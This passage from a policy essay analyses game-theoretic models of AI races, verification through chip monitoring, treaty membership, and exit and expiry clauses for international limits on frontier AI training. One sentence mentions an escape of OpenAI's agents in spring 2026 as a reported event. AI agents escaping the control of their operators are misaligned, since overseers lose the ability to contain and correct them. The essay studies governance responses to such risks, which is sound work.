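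Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion. In their model, two countries choose at the same time between a normal programme and a faster one with less attention to safety. Both are likely to choose the faster one if the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks. If the risks are greater, they may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable. One country always develops AGI in this model, so cooperation means developing it more carefully.

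Others also find that the danger can make cooperation possible. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the race a trust dilemma, in which each country would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, extends a model of the race to include risks that accumulate, such as misuse and misalignment, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

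Tan responds that Abraham and colleagues describe countries that haven't started racing yet. The distinction is fair, but two countries that are already racing can still stop together if each can see that the other has stopped. Tan's result mainly explains why neither will stop alone.

Tan also expects verification to work better early. As long as inspectors can confirm that a rival is far from deploying AGI, the leader has time to be careful. But if they report that one country is almost ready, the other may rush to deploy an unsafe system to avoid losing the race. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with a promise to share the prize. In the example with a disaster cost of 100, the second country would need a 40% share for both to wait as long as is jointly best.

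### Seeing the other side stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies how quickly each rival needs to learn that the other has stopped. In its model, two companies scale up their technology until they decide to stop permanently. Scaling increases a company's own profits and reduces its rival's, but it also risks a disaster that would end the profits of both. The model could also describe two countries.

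In this model, each company wants to continue, whatever the other does, while the danger is small compared with the profits. Once the danger is large enough, each wants to stop if the other does too. An agreement can therefore come too early, because companies that still gain by continuing have no reason to keep it.

The main result is that the race stops at a predictable point if each company sees immediately when the other stops and knows that the other is rational. The companies go at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than a company that always wrongly believes its rival is about to stop. At this upper limit, a company can safely stop because its rival will see it stop and then prefer to stop too.

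If news of a stop arrives too slowly, both companies may continue until a disaster occurs. Even with faster news, each would like the other to stop first, and each may fear that its rival will never stop. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a company takes an average of two units of time to notice that the other has stopped, while a disaster takes an average of only one to arrive. If each company thinks there is less than about a 9% chance that the other is rational, they always race to disaster. Between 9% and 17%, they may race or stop together. Above 17%, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. These thresholds are low because continuing is so dangerous in this example that even a small chance of stopping the race is worth taking.

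Faster detection can also make an agreement less stable. If both companies plan to stop on the same day, each may be tempted to continue until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. The faster it can confirm this, the less it risks by waiting to stop. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore break an agreement that a larger improvement would make stable.

Fudenberg and Koh report that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both favoured a pause if all their competitors joined. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve. A real pause would also be harder to maintain than the one in the model, because companies could start again later with more chips.

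### The case for stopping before dangerous systems exist

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and requires approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The Chinese company DeepSeek used more than the upper limit, roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations, to train its R1 model. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

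The draft would cover the whole world because a lead doesn't last long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but others didn't, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. In Gan's model, a lone leader with a similar lead stays ahead for 12 months, because the follower can learn less and less from the leader. Even 12 months is short if making superintelligence safe takes decades, which Scher and colleagues consider possible.

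They give several reasons not to wait. Nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will become dangerous, so a government that plans to stop just in time may stop too late. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, a treaty also has to control who runs it, which requires more intrusive inspections. A model that can do AI research could also help its owners get round limits on chips by finding more efficient methods.

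The number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of capability has also fallen about threefold a year. At this rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take only 10²² just over four years from now, and anyone could then train it without approval under the draft's limits. Progress can also come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary operations about sevenfold, equivalent to roughly two years of normal progress.

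The draft therefore bans research that advances towards superintelligence, as well as large training runs. Scher and colleagues believe the research ban is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. But a few people working on an algorithm are much harder to find than a data centre, and a government can't easily prove that none of its scientists are doing such work.

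The argument is strongest for tracking chips early, since every untracked chip makes later inspections harder, and weaker for imposing this limit now. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, but a government that thinks the danger is much smaller may prefer not to commit yet. They acknowledge that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to accept the full agreement, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, which would at least make a later agreement easier to verify.

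### Is verification getting easier or harder?

Inspection is already difficult. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are so closely mixed that inspectors would have to learn a country's military and economic secrets to tell them apart. They suggest that leading states and companies instead agree on standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, that make military systems recognisable. This could help monitor weapons, but it wouldn't limit the training of civilian models.

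Chips that monitor their own use could reduce the number of secrets inspectors have to see. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* predicts that countries could build a basic version fairly quickly but would need more time to make it highly secure. Existing security chips probably aren't good enough, because manufacturers rush them to market and design them for less serious threats. Rivals could design a new chip together, or each side could build its own security processor, with the system locking if the two processors disagreed.

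Even a good design would need protection during manufacture. Inspectors would monitor the factories and take some finished devices apart. If 1,000 devices were compromised and inspectors examined one in a thousand of all devices made, they would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one of the compromised ones. Governments would also have to register powerful chips made without the new mechanism. The later they introduce it, the more of these chips will exist, although many will be much less useful after a few years.

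Verification will probably become harder if governments simply wait, because chips will spread and training will become cheaper. If they use the time to develop and test equipment, in three years they may be able to verify an agreement that they couldn't verify today.

### Can governments agree before a crisis?

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that conflicting interests and timing problems make meaningful agreement in advance nearly impossible. The United States needs little from other countries to regulate AI, and both it and China increasingly guard the information inspectors would need. Smaller countries have little leverage over either.

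Governments' views of AI change faster than diplomats can negotiate. When a government discovers a new danger or benefit, it may hand the talks to more senior officials, who have little reason to accept their predecessors' compromises. Talks about deepfakes or jobs could turn into talks about national security. Leicht gives the example of the EU's AI Act, which began as technical product regulation and almost failed after AI became politically important.

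Events so far have largely supported Leicht's view. The talks on the Council of Europe convention survived the arrival of ChatGPT but didn't produce limits on frontier training, and the incident-reporting channel between the United States and China resembles the narrow bilateral deals that Leicht considers possible. But if governments do change their minds so quickly, their refusal today is weak evidence of what they will accept in two years.

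Leicht expects the important agreements to follow crises, such as a major cyberattack or the spread of dangerous AI to a rogue actor. Such agreements would be narrow, and leaders would negotiate them in a hurry. This could work for harms that countries can survive and learn from, but it is a poor plan for the permanent loss of control that worries Scher and colleagues most. Leicht also concedes that waiting until everyone understands AI may mean acting too late.

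### Would a serious accident help?

Researchers call a serious but survivable accident a "warning shot". Tan predicts that a warning shot would do little to stop a race, because it would raise the expected harm from a disaster, and that harm does not affect the decision to go first.

An accident could even make the race worse. Suppose each country believes that its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. If a disaster would mean a loss of 100, each country expects to lose 30 by going second and 20 by going first, so each would want to go first however small the prize. If an accident convinced both that a disaster would be even worse, each would become more anxious to get ahead. For example, an American government that blamed an accident on careless Chinese engineers might speed up its own programme.

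But an accident could also make an agreement possible. In the earlier example, a country could gain 2 by breaking an agreement if the loss from a disaster was 20, but would lose 14 if that loss was 100. If an accident convinced both countries that the higher figure was right, neither would want to break the agreement as long as it expected the other to comply. They would still have to arrange to stop together, and each would need to know that the other had reached the same conclusion.

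An accident is therefore more likely to help bring about an agreement if its cause is clear and applies to both countries' systems. A joint investigation could establish this, but the country where the accident happened might not want to share the evidence. The escape of OpenAI's agents in the spring of 2026 wasn't enough to produce limits on training.

### What governments could prepare

Leaders' willingness to act may last only a few months after an accident. Drafting alone took two years for the Council of Europe convention, so governments that have no text ready would probably miss the opportunity.

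Leicht recommends keeping short, practical proposals "in the drawer" for leaders to use in an emergency. The proposals should consist of parts that governments can adopt separately, so that a disagreement about one doesn't block the rest. Leicht also suggests informing officials in countries such as Switzerland, Qatar and India, which might host or mediate the talks. Without such preparation, leaders may repeat the mistakes of the 1919 Versailles peace talks. In Leicht's account, the leaders at Versailles ignored experts and let public anger shape the terms.

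Having the text of an agreement ready would save little time if inspectors then needed three years to build their equipment. Governments could run trial inspections now, register their largest groups of chips, and agree on what would count as a serious incident.

They could also prepare their responses to cheating. In Gan's example, each month that a country needs to restart its programme shortens the pause by about four months. A country that could restart immediately, instead of after two months, would extend the pause from about 11 months to 19. To do this, it would need to keep its engineers and data centres ready to resume the race, and its rival would need some way to tell that readiness apart from preparations to cheat.

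## How the number of members affects the decision to join

A country that negotiates with a single rival has to predict only one other country's decision. In a wider agreement, the number of other countries that join also matters, and it can be a reason to wait or to join quickly.

Some agreements provide a public good, such as a cleaner atmosphere or published safety research, that also benefits countries outside the agreement. Each country would therefore like the others to join and bear the burden. Other agreements work like clubs, benefiting only their members and becoming more useful as more countries join. No country wants to be the only member, but many may want to join once there are ten.

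### Why at most three countries join

Harstad derives a well-known result about public goods from a simple climate model. Suppose ten countries each decide how far to cut emissions below the level they would choose on their own. A cut of x costs a country x²/2 and gives each of the other countries a benefit of x. Countries outside a treaty make no such cuts, while members choose the cuts that are best for their group.

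In a treaty with m members, each extra unit that one member cuts benefits each of the other m − 1 members by 1. When a member has already cut x units, the next unit costs it x, so each member cuts m − 1 units. Each member gains (m − 1)² from the others' cuts, and its own cuts cost half that, so its net gain is (m − 1)²/2.

If a member leaves, the remaining m − 1 members each cut by only m − 2. The country that leaves gains (m − 1)(m − 2) without making any cuts itself. It does at least as well by staying only if (m − 1)/2 is at least m − 2, which requires m to be at most 3.

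| Members | Cut by each member | Gain from staying | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 10 | 9 | 40.5 | 72 |

Making cuts cheaper or more beneficial changes the gains from staying and from leaving by the same proportion, so the limit remains three members. In Kolstad and Ulph's model, the number of members depends instead on the size of the danger.

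With three members, the ten countries gain 48 in total, out of a possible 405. Each member gains 2 and each of the seven outsiders gains 6, so a country that expects a treaty to form without it would rather stay out.

A less demanding treaty can keep more members. Suppose members make only two-ninths of the cuts that would be best for the group. If all ten join, each cuts by 2, the same as in the three-member treaty. Each then gains 16 whether it stays or leaves, and the total gain is 160. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) finds that such a treaty can start with a few members and grow large over time.

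Countries could also form several small treaties. Harstad points out that most models unrealistically allow only one. In the example, three treaties with three members each would produce a total gain of 144.

The limit of three also assumes that when one country leaves, no others follow. The result changes if others may leave too and nobody can rejoin. Each country in a five-member treaty gains 8. A country that left would gain 12 if the other four stayed, but a four-member treaty isn't stable, so a second country would leave too and the first would gain only 6. Treaties with five members can therefore last, and so can treaties with eight.

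### When members choose the treaty's length

Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* reports that real environmental agreements have 25 members on average. *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016) offers an explanation based on the hold-up problem. This problem usually makes short treaties worse, but the prospect of a short treaty can also discourage countries from staying out.

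In their model, countries cut emissions and invest in clean technology, but the treaty covers only emissions. Once the members see who has joined, they decide how long the treaty will last. If a country they expected is missing, they may sign a short treaty and hope that country joins the next one. With new talks approaching, members invest no more than they would without a treaty. This also hurts the missing country, which would have benefited from their investments.

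Suppose that in the ten-country example, clean technology costs as much as cutting energy use and is equally effective, but its costs and benefits arrive one period later, so countries value them at 90% of immediate ones. If all ten countries join, each gains 40.5 from lower energy use and about 36.5 from investment, or 77 per period. A country that stays out would gain about 137 if the other nine signed a long treaty. If they sign a one-period treaty instead, it still gains 72 from their lower energy use but nothing from extra investment, so it does better by joining.

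The other nine would choose the short treaty. Each loses about 29 because of the lower investment but gains about 16 in every later period once the tenth country has joined.

With these numbers, a treaty could keep as many as 21 members. If clean technology cost twice as much, the treaty could keep no more than four, because a country that stayed out would lose less when the others stopped investing. At most three countries join if the treaty also fixes investments, or if its length is set in advance. Eichner and Kollenbach (2023) show that large treaties are also impossible in a version of the model where countries can cheaply build technology that works quickly.

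Members of an AI agreement might similarly put pressure on an important country that stays out by investing less in shared safety research or inspection equipment. But this would be dangerous if the research is needed to prevent a catastrophe. The country might also use the time to gain such a large lead that it no longer wants to join. The mechanism therefore suits agreements on ordinary safety research better than limits on frontier training.

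### Agreements that become more useful as they grow

A telephone is useless if no one else has one. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) uses this example to explain network externalities, where each new member changes the value of membership for the others. The effect can also be indirect, as when people who buy a popular computer benefit because more companies write software for it.

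Katz and Shapiro show that expectations about a network's size can be self-fulfilling. If buyers expect one company's network to dominate, they will pay more to join it, and it does dominate. With different expectations, several companies can share the market, even if costs and preferences are the same.

Whether a state gains from joining an international club can depend on how many others have joined. Suppose ten states can join a club in which each member's payoff is the number of other members minus 4, while outsiders get 0. A state that joins alone loses 4. If all ten join, each gains 5. A new member breaks even if there are four others and gains 1 if there are five. The club's critical mass is therefore five members, after which any state still outside would gain by joining.

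Either every state joins or none does, depending on what states expect the others to do. If a state thinks each of the other nine will join with the same probability, it should join if that probability is above 44%. Small changes in confidence around this level could decide whether the club succeeds.

In 1985, the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner examined whether companies could get stuck with an old standard when they would all prefer a new one. They found that this can't happen if the companies have the same preferences and know it. In the ten-state example, if states decide one after another in public and know one another's payoffs, the first will join because it can work out that the others will follow.

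But if companies don't know one another's preferences, each may wait for the others even though all would like to switch. Farrell and Saloner called this excess inertia. Talking solves the problem if they all want to switch, but it can make inertia worse if their preferences differ. Governments considering a club could therefore benefit from stating early and credibly whether they would join if others did.

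Excess inertia can also occur because a change takes time. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) points out that early adopters bear most of the losses from being incompatible with everyone else. Suppose one state joins the ten-state club each year. The first state loses 4 in its first year, then 3, 2 and 1, and only recovers its losses at the end of the ninth year. The sixth state gains every year, starting with the year it joins.

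### Clauses that delay entry into force

A treaty can remove the danger of signing first by entering into force only when enough states have joined. Suppose the ten-state club starts once it has six members. If only five states sign, they have no obligations and lose nothing. If six sign, each gains 1, and the other four then have a reason to join. Signing therefore never leaves a state worse off than staying out.

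The number of members required for the treaty to take effect has to be high enough to protect the first members, but not so high that a few states can block it. If the threshold were four, the members would each lose 1 until another state joined. If it were ten, any state could block the treaty, and might demand concessions for its signature.

Even with a threshold of six, a state may prefer to let others sign first. It can join later on the same terms, and meanwhile its government avoids a difficult vote in parliament. If more than four states wait, the treaty never takes effect. The threshold makes it safe to sign early, but governments may still need an incentive to do so.

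Thresholds work differently for public goods. In the emissions example, suppose a treaty takes effect only if all ten countries join. If one country stays out, the others won't make cuts that it can benefit from. It therefore gains 40.5 by joining and nothing by staying out.

But the other nine might go ahead anyway, because they could still gain 32 each by signing a new treaty among themselves. A country that expects this will stay out and gain 72. The threshold works only if countries believe that the others would abandon the treaty.

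According to *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), almost all environmental treaties require a minimum number of ratifications. In the model in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2009), countries choose the minimum themselves and agree on one that brings some countries into the treaty but leaves others out. Countries may therefore accept such a minimum even though it limits their own chances of benefiting without contributing.

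### Benefits for members only

Countries can sometimes turn a public good into a club by adding benefits that outsiders don't receive. *Earth stewardship* describes economist William Nordhaus's proposal for a climate treaty whose members give one another trade benefits. The threat of trade restrictions also helped the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer.

Suppose each country in the emissions example also gains 4 from trade with every other country, but treaty members stop trading with outsiders. If all ten join, each gains 76.5, with 40.5 from the treaty and 36 from trade. A country that left would lose all its trade and gain only 72 from the others' cuts, so it would stay. But a country that joined alone would also lose all its trade. With the trade ban, joining is worthwhile only when at least seven other countries are members.

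*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) similarly concludes that linking trade to a public good creates at best a coordination problem, with no guarantee of the better outcome. In the paper's experiments, the link could help or hurt, depending on how much people stood to gain from trade compared with the public good. Governments could reduce the risk by starting the trade ban only when enough countries have joined, which in the example would be eight.

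People don't always choose the better arrangement. In *Tipping Versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2017), groups chose between two games. One was a prisoners' dilemma, in which everyone would do best if all cooperated, but each person gained by not cooperating. In the other, people wanted to cooperate once enough others did, though the best possible result was sometimes lower. The groups that eventually chose the second game did better, but many kept choosing the prisoners' dilemma. Negotiators might similarly choose an ambitious treaty that no country has a reason to keep over a more modest one that could last.

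### What founders gain and what they risk

States that help found a club usually write its rules. They can choose tests their own companies already pass, decide where to build a shared data centre, and fill the first senior posts. Later members have to accept these arrangements or persuade the founders to change them. A club could also offer founders lower fees or a larger share of computing time, which would give states a reason not to wait for others to sign.

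But early members may also choose a poor standard and make it hard to replace. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) shows how this happens when technologies improve as more people use them. In one example, technology A is worth 10 to its first user, and its value rises by 1 for every ten people who adopt it. Technology B is worth only 4 to its first user, but its value rises by 3 for every ten.

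If people arrive one at a time and each chooses what is best at that moment, everyone chooses A. After 90 people have adopted A, it is worth 19 to the next person, whereas B would be worth 31 if all 90 had chosen it instead. But nobody wants to switch alone, because B is worth only 4 with no users.

Railways show how long an early choice can last. The British engineer George Stephenson used a track width of 4 feet 8½ inches because he knew it from horse-drawn coal wagons near Newcastle. Puffert's *Path Dependence* reports that more than half of the world's railway routes now have this width, although most engineers have favoured wider tracks. A railway that chose a different width could not run its trains on its neighbours' lines.

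The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue that such mistakes are rarer than Arthur's example suggests. If people can see that B will be better, its owner can pay early users to adopt it and recover the money later. In the example, payments totalling about 63 to the first 20 people would be enough. Puffert answers that people often can't tell which technology will turn out better. This is a serious problem for AI, since a government can't subsidise the best safety test before anyone knows which one that is.

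Early members also risk being stranded in a small club. If only three states joined the ten-state club, each would lose 2 for as long as it stayed. Even a successful club may lose its members to a newer one. *Product Introduction with Network Externalities* (Katz and Shapiro, 1992) describes conditions under which buyers rush into a new, incompatible technology, although economists used to assume that network externalities favour existing products. A state that has trained inspectors and written laws for one AI standard could then have to do both again for another.

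Countries can correct a poor safety test more easily than they can recover what they have invested in a shared data centre, though companies that have designed their products around the test will object.

### Shared compute, certification and training limits

Some benefits of a club such as a shared compute pool grow much more with membership than others. Suppose a group of countries trains an AI model at a cost of 120, split equally, and the model is worth 20 to each member. Six countries would break even, while twelve would gain 10 each, because each would pay less and all of them could still use the same model.

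Computing time is different, because two countries can't use the same chip at the same moment. If the number of members doubles, the pool needs roughly twice as many chips to give each the same amount of time. New members help pay for the building, staff and software, but the savings are smaller than for a shared model. A shared model would become a public good if the members published it for anyone to download. Other countries could then benefit without paying, and fewer would want to be founders.

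Certification tied to market access has stronger network externalities. A company that passes one test could sell in every member country, so each new member makes the certificate more valuable. Countries without large markets would gain most from recognising one another's certificates. In Katz and Shapiro's 1985 model, companies with large networks tend to resist compatibility, even when it would benefit society, while companies with small networks tend to favour it. The United States may therefore be less interested in a common AI standard than Britain, which plans to seek one at the 2027 G20 summit.

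If certification also gives access to chips, who joins matters more than how many join. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, which drafted the institute's treaty, says that a few companies control the supply. American firms design most AI chips, and TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of them. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the smallest circuits, and three South Korean and American companies dominate the market for the memory that AI chips need.

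A club that included these countries could offer valuable access to chips from the start, even if no other country had joined. But this access is a reward only for countries that can't make enough chips themselves. China is trying to build its own version of each part of the supply chain, and the threat of exclusion gives it another reason to continue.

Limits on frontier training mainly provide a public good. A country outside the treaty would be safer because the members had stopped such training, and it could also catch up with them. Staying out is therefore more attractive than in the climate example, where an outsider gets cleaner air but not a decisive lead.

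However, a country can't benefit from the others' restraint if its own AI programme could still cause the disaster. Suppose three countries can build a dangerous system. Complying with a limit costs each country 30, and the limit prevents a harm of 40 to each only if all three comply. A country that is sure the other two will comply gains 10 by complying. If it isn't sure, it should comply only if it thinks there is at least a 75% chance that both others will. A country that expects a harm of only 20 would refuse even if the others were certain to comply.

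Countries also need to know roughly where the danger begins. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* explains that large polluters have a reason to cooperate if they know that crossing a certain threshold will cause a catastrophe. If they don't know where the threshold is, each may again prefer to leave the effort to others. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* suggests from experiments that this uncertainty may have to fall to between 10% and 30% of the threshold's value before groups act together. Even groups that received an early warning failed to take a precautionary approach.

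Nobody can say precisely how much computing power is dangerous. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, the largest training runs that need approval use a hundred times as much computing power as the smallest. A government that accepted such a limit would have to be willing to give up some runs that would have been harmless. Most governments probably don't fear AI enough to do that now.

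### The cost of non-members

Members of a training agreement have to monitor the countries outside it, and a smaller group has more outsiders to monitor and fewer members to share the cost. Suppose ten countries could train dangerous models and monitoring each outsider costs 2 a year. Two members would pay 8 each, five would pay 2 each, and nine would pay about 0.2 each. Monitoring costs can therefore give even a public-good agreement something like a critical mass.

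The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects these costs to discourage smaller countries most, because they have smaller economies and less experienced intelligence services. It proposes that the United States, China and other large economies join first and do most of the early monitoring. Richer members would also help poorer ones pay. This solves the problem for small countries, but it assumes that the large economies, which are the hardest to persuade, have already joined.

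Outsiders can weaken the agreement without building superintelligence themselves. A member might secretly move its research to a country outside the agreement, or its scientists might accept jobs there. Companies that don't have to pay for safety checks could offer cheaper AI services, which would lead competitors inside the treaty to lobby their governments to leave. If members with large data centres doubt that they can stop an outsider from reaching superintelligence, they may abandon the limits and race to build it themselves.

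To prevent this, the MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes giving members access to shared computing clusters for beneficial uses, denying outsiders advanced chips, and banning imports of outsiders' AI services. Members would also forbid their citizens and companies from helping with prohibited research anywhere in the world. Outsiders' existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete. A member that wanted to leave would have to spend 12 months helping to make its large chip clusters unusable for building superintelligence.

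If a country still tried to build superintelligence, the members would respond first with sanctions, then with cyberattacks, and finally by seizing or disabling its hardware. But a treaty doesn't bind a state that hasn't consented to it, so members would need some other legal justification for attacking an outsider's data centre. The threat of these measures could persuade some countries to join and others to hide their programmes. It would do little to deter a nuclear power that believed the members were bluffing.

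The MIRI Technical Governance Team makes a good case that the treaty could still be useful if a few small countries stayed out, because they can't easily get enough chips. This wouldn't be true if the United States or China stayed out.

### What middle powers can start

Middle powers, such as Britain, Japan, Canada and South Korea, have considerable influence but don't lead the AI race. They can't limit the largest American and Chinese training runs. Epoch AI estimates that countries other than the United States and China have received only about 18% of the AI compute supplied since 2022. But middle powers could start clubs that don't need either of those countries as a member.

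Whether such a club can survive depends on how much its members contribute to one another. In the ten-state example, eight middle powers without the two leaders would gain 3 each. But if each contributed only half as much to the others, perhaps because its market was small, each would lose 0.5. They would then need at least one leader to join. If that leader was worth 3 to each of the eight, each would gain 2.5.

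An entry-into-force clause should therefore consider what members contribute as well as how many there are. For certification, it could require that member states together make up a certain share of the market for AI services. If it required only six members, the club might start on time with six small markets and offer a certificate that no large company wanted.

A certification club is probably the most promising of these. The EU already regulates AI products sold to its roughly 450 million people, and American companies want to keep selling there. If Britain, Japan and Canada accepted the same tests, companies would have more reason to take them. But the US government might retaliate against rules it considered unfair to American companies, so each government would want to know that the others wouldn't give in separately.

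Middle powers could also buy computing time together or train a model for public services and research. Their shared resources would be small by American standards, but they could be useful even without the world's most capable model. Members would still depend on foreign chips unless they could persuade the United States to guarantee the supply.

A training limit among middle powers would do little to reduce the danger while the leading countries kept training without one. But middle powers could promise not to host large training runs without inspections. Most host none today, so they would give up little, and companies would have fewer places to move if the leading countries later agreed on limits. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan could contribute more by controlling exports of chipmaking equipment, memory and chips, though all three rely on American military support and would find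 it hard to act against Washington's wishes.

If the United States or China wanted to join later, it might insist on rewriting the rules. The founders would be in a stronger position if their companies, inspectors and courts already used the existing rules and the club worked well without the newcomer. If the club had never reached critical mass, their position would be much weaker, because the newcomer could offer each of them a separate deal.

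## Terms that allow early commitment under uncertainty

A government that joins an agreement early may later find that it didn't need one, and how much it loses depends on the terms. In the earlier example, with a harm of 100, a probability of 0.4 and an agreement that costs 30, committing now was worth 10 and waiting was worth 28. A government that couldn't recover any of the cost did better to wait unless the chance of losing the opportunity was above about 64%.

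Suppose states can leave as soon as they learn that the danger isn't real, and have lost only 5 by then. They gain 70 if the danger is real and lose 5 if it isn't, so committing now is worth 25. Waiting is still worth 28 if the opportunity stays open, but committing now is better if the chance that it will close is more than about 11%. If the harm is 1,000, being able to leave lowers this threshold from about 5% to below 1%.

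However, the evidence states get may be wrong. If they rely on a study that is right 80% of the time, and leave if it indicates there is no danger, committing now is worth 16 and waiting is worth 18.8. The threshold is then about 15%, compared with 47% if leaving recovers nothing. But in 8% of cases they would leave even though the danger is real.

### Leaving with notice

Members can also leave for reasons unrelated to new evidence. Suppose an easy exit creates a risk that one member will leave for a short-term gain and the agreement will collapse even though the danger is real. With a harm of 100, an easy exit is still better than no exit as long as that risk is below 50%. With a harm of 1,000, the risk has to be below about 4%. These thresholds assume that an agreement with no exit would hold, but governments can also break a treaty they can't lawfully leave.

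Helfer (2013), in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, compares exit clauses to insurance. They encourage more states to join and accept stricter obligations, but members have less reason to invest in an agreement if they fear that others will leave. Under the Vienna Convention, a state can generally withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause only if all the parties consent or clearly meant to allow withdrawal.

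In a random sample of 142 treaties that Helfer describes, 60% had an exit clause, and most of these clauses required six or twelve months' notice. More than half of the security treaties had no exit clause. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004, but they involved only 3.5% of the 5,416 multilateral treaties in the count. This suggests that an exit clause rarely causes a treaty to unravel, though most of these treaties required much less of their members than a limit on frontier AI training would.

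Requiring notice before withdrawal gives the other members time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the threat that the other country will restart its own programme deters a country from cheating during a pause. A country that gives notice announces its plans, so the other can prepare to restart before the first may lawfully train a larger model. Lawful withdrawal therefore weakens deterrence less than secret cheating does, provided that inspections continue until the notice period ends. The notice period is worth very little if the departing country can expel the inspectors on the first day.

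Scher and colleagues would make leaving much harder. Their draft treaty has no end date, and a departing member must spend its 12 months' notice helping to disable its large chip clusters. They also suggest moving important data centres to third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy them if a member left.

These terms would discourage opportunistic exits, but they would remove most of the insurance. A member that became convinced AI was safe would still have to give up its largest data centres, so it would lose far more than the 5 in the example. A government that already thinks the danger is grave could accept this, but one that is unsure would have more reason to wait.

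Instead of leaving, a member could suspend its obligations for a while. The world trade agreement in force from 1947 to 1994 allowed this when imports seriously injured a country's producers, and members used the clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994. At first they often compensated the countries they had harmed, but later they rarely did. Suspension would be dangerous in an agreement limiting AI training, since a country could train a powerful model in a few months and keep it after the suspension ended.

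### Agreements that expire

Many treaties have a fixed term, so members can leave at the end without withdrawing. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos explains when this is better than a permanent agreement. In her model, two risk-averse states know their total gain from an agreement but not how it will be divided between them in practice. They can either sign one agreement for two periods or sign for one period and then renegotiate.

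By the end of the first period, each state has noisy evidence about its share. In Koremenos's example, a state starts a joint research project and then finds that its national income is $50 billion higher than it expected. It can't tell how much of the extra income came from the project and how much from a good harvest.

In the model, the states gain more by renegotiating when they are more uncertain about their shares, because they can correct an unfair division. They gain less when there is more noise, because they learn less before they meet again.

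In Koremenos's simulations, each state expects to gain 4 per period, but the actual division may be 6 and 2. If this uneven division is fairly unlikely, the states prefer a single agreement, because renegotiation costs something. If it is more likely, they prefer two short agreements, unless their incomes also fluctuate enough for other reasons. In a version with more periods, the more their incomes fluctuate for these other reasons, the longer they should wait before renegotiating.

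*Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) tested a related model on a random sample of treaties about economics, the environment, human rights and security. States used fixed terms more often when they faced more uncertainty and were more averse to risk, and less often when such terms were costly. In a random sample reported in *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2016), most treaties had fixed terms, including over 80% of economic treaties and just over half of environmental ones.

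Fixed terms may also save time. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that negotiations took twice as long for treaties without a fixed term as for short-term ones. This fits Fearon's argument that states bargain harder over terms they will have to live with for longer, though some of the difference could arise because states choose permanent treaties for harder subjects. Faster negotiation is a substantial advantage for AI, where even a year's delay matters.

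Koremenos's 2001 model fits AI imperfectly. States in the model learn their shares of the gains once and can then sign a permanent agreement, whereas new AI methods could keep changing who gains from a training limit. For repeated shocks like these, Koremenos suggests a series of short agreements or, when there are too many members to renegotiate easily, an institution with the power to adjust the terms.

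The model also assumes that bargaining power stays the same, so renegotiation restores the original division. If one country had taken a large lead in AI by then, it would probably demand more. The weaker country would then have less reason to renegotiate and might prefer a long agreement, even if it was very unsure of its share.

### Racing towards the end date

A known end date gives members a reason to prepare for the commitment to lapse. Suppose being ready when a training limit ends is worth 100 to a country and costs it 20. The country will prepare if it thinks the chance that the others won't renew is above 20%. Once a rival sees it building new data centres, the rival will think renewal is less likely and will have a reason to prepare too.

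Governments raised this objection in the 1960s while negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Supporters of a permanent treaty argued that a fixed end date would pressure states to acquire nuclear weapons by then. As a compromise, negotiators agreed that the parties would vote after 25 years on how long to extend the treaty, so it would not expire automatically.

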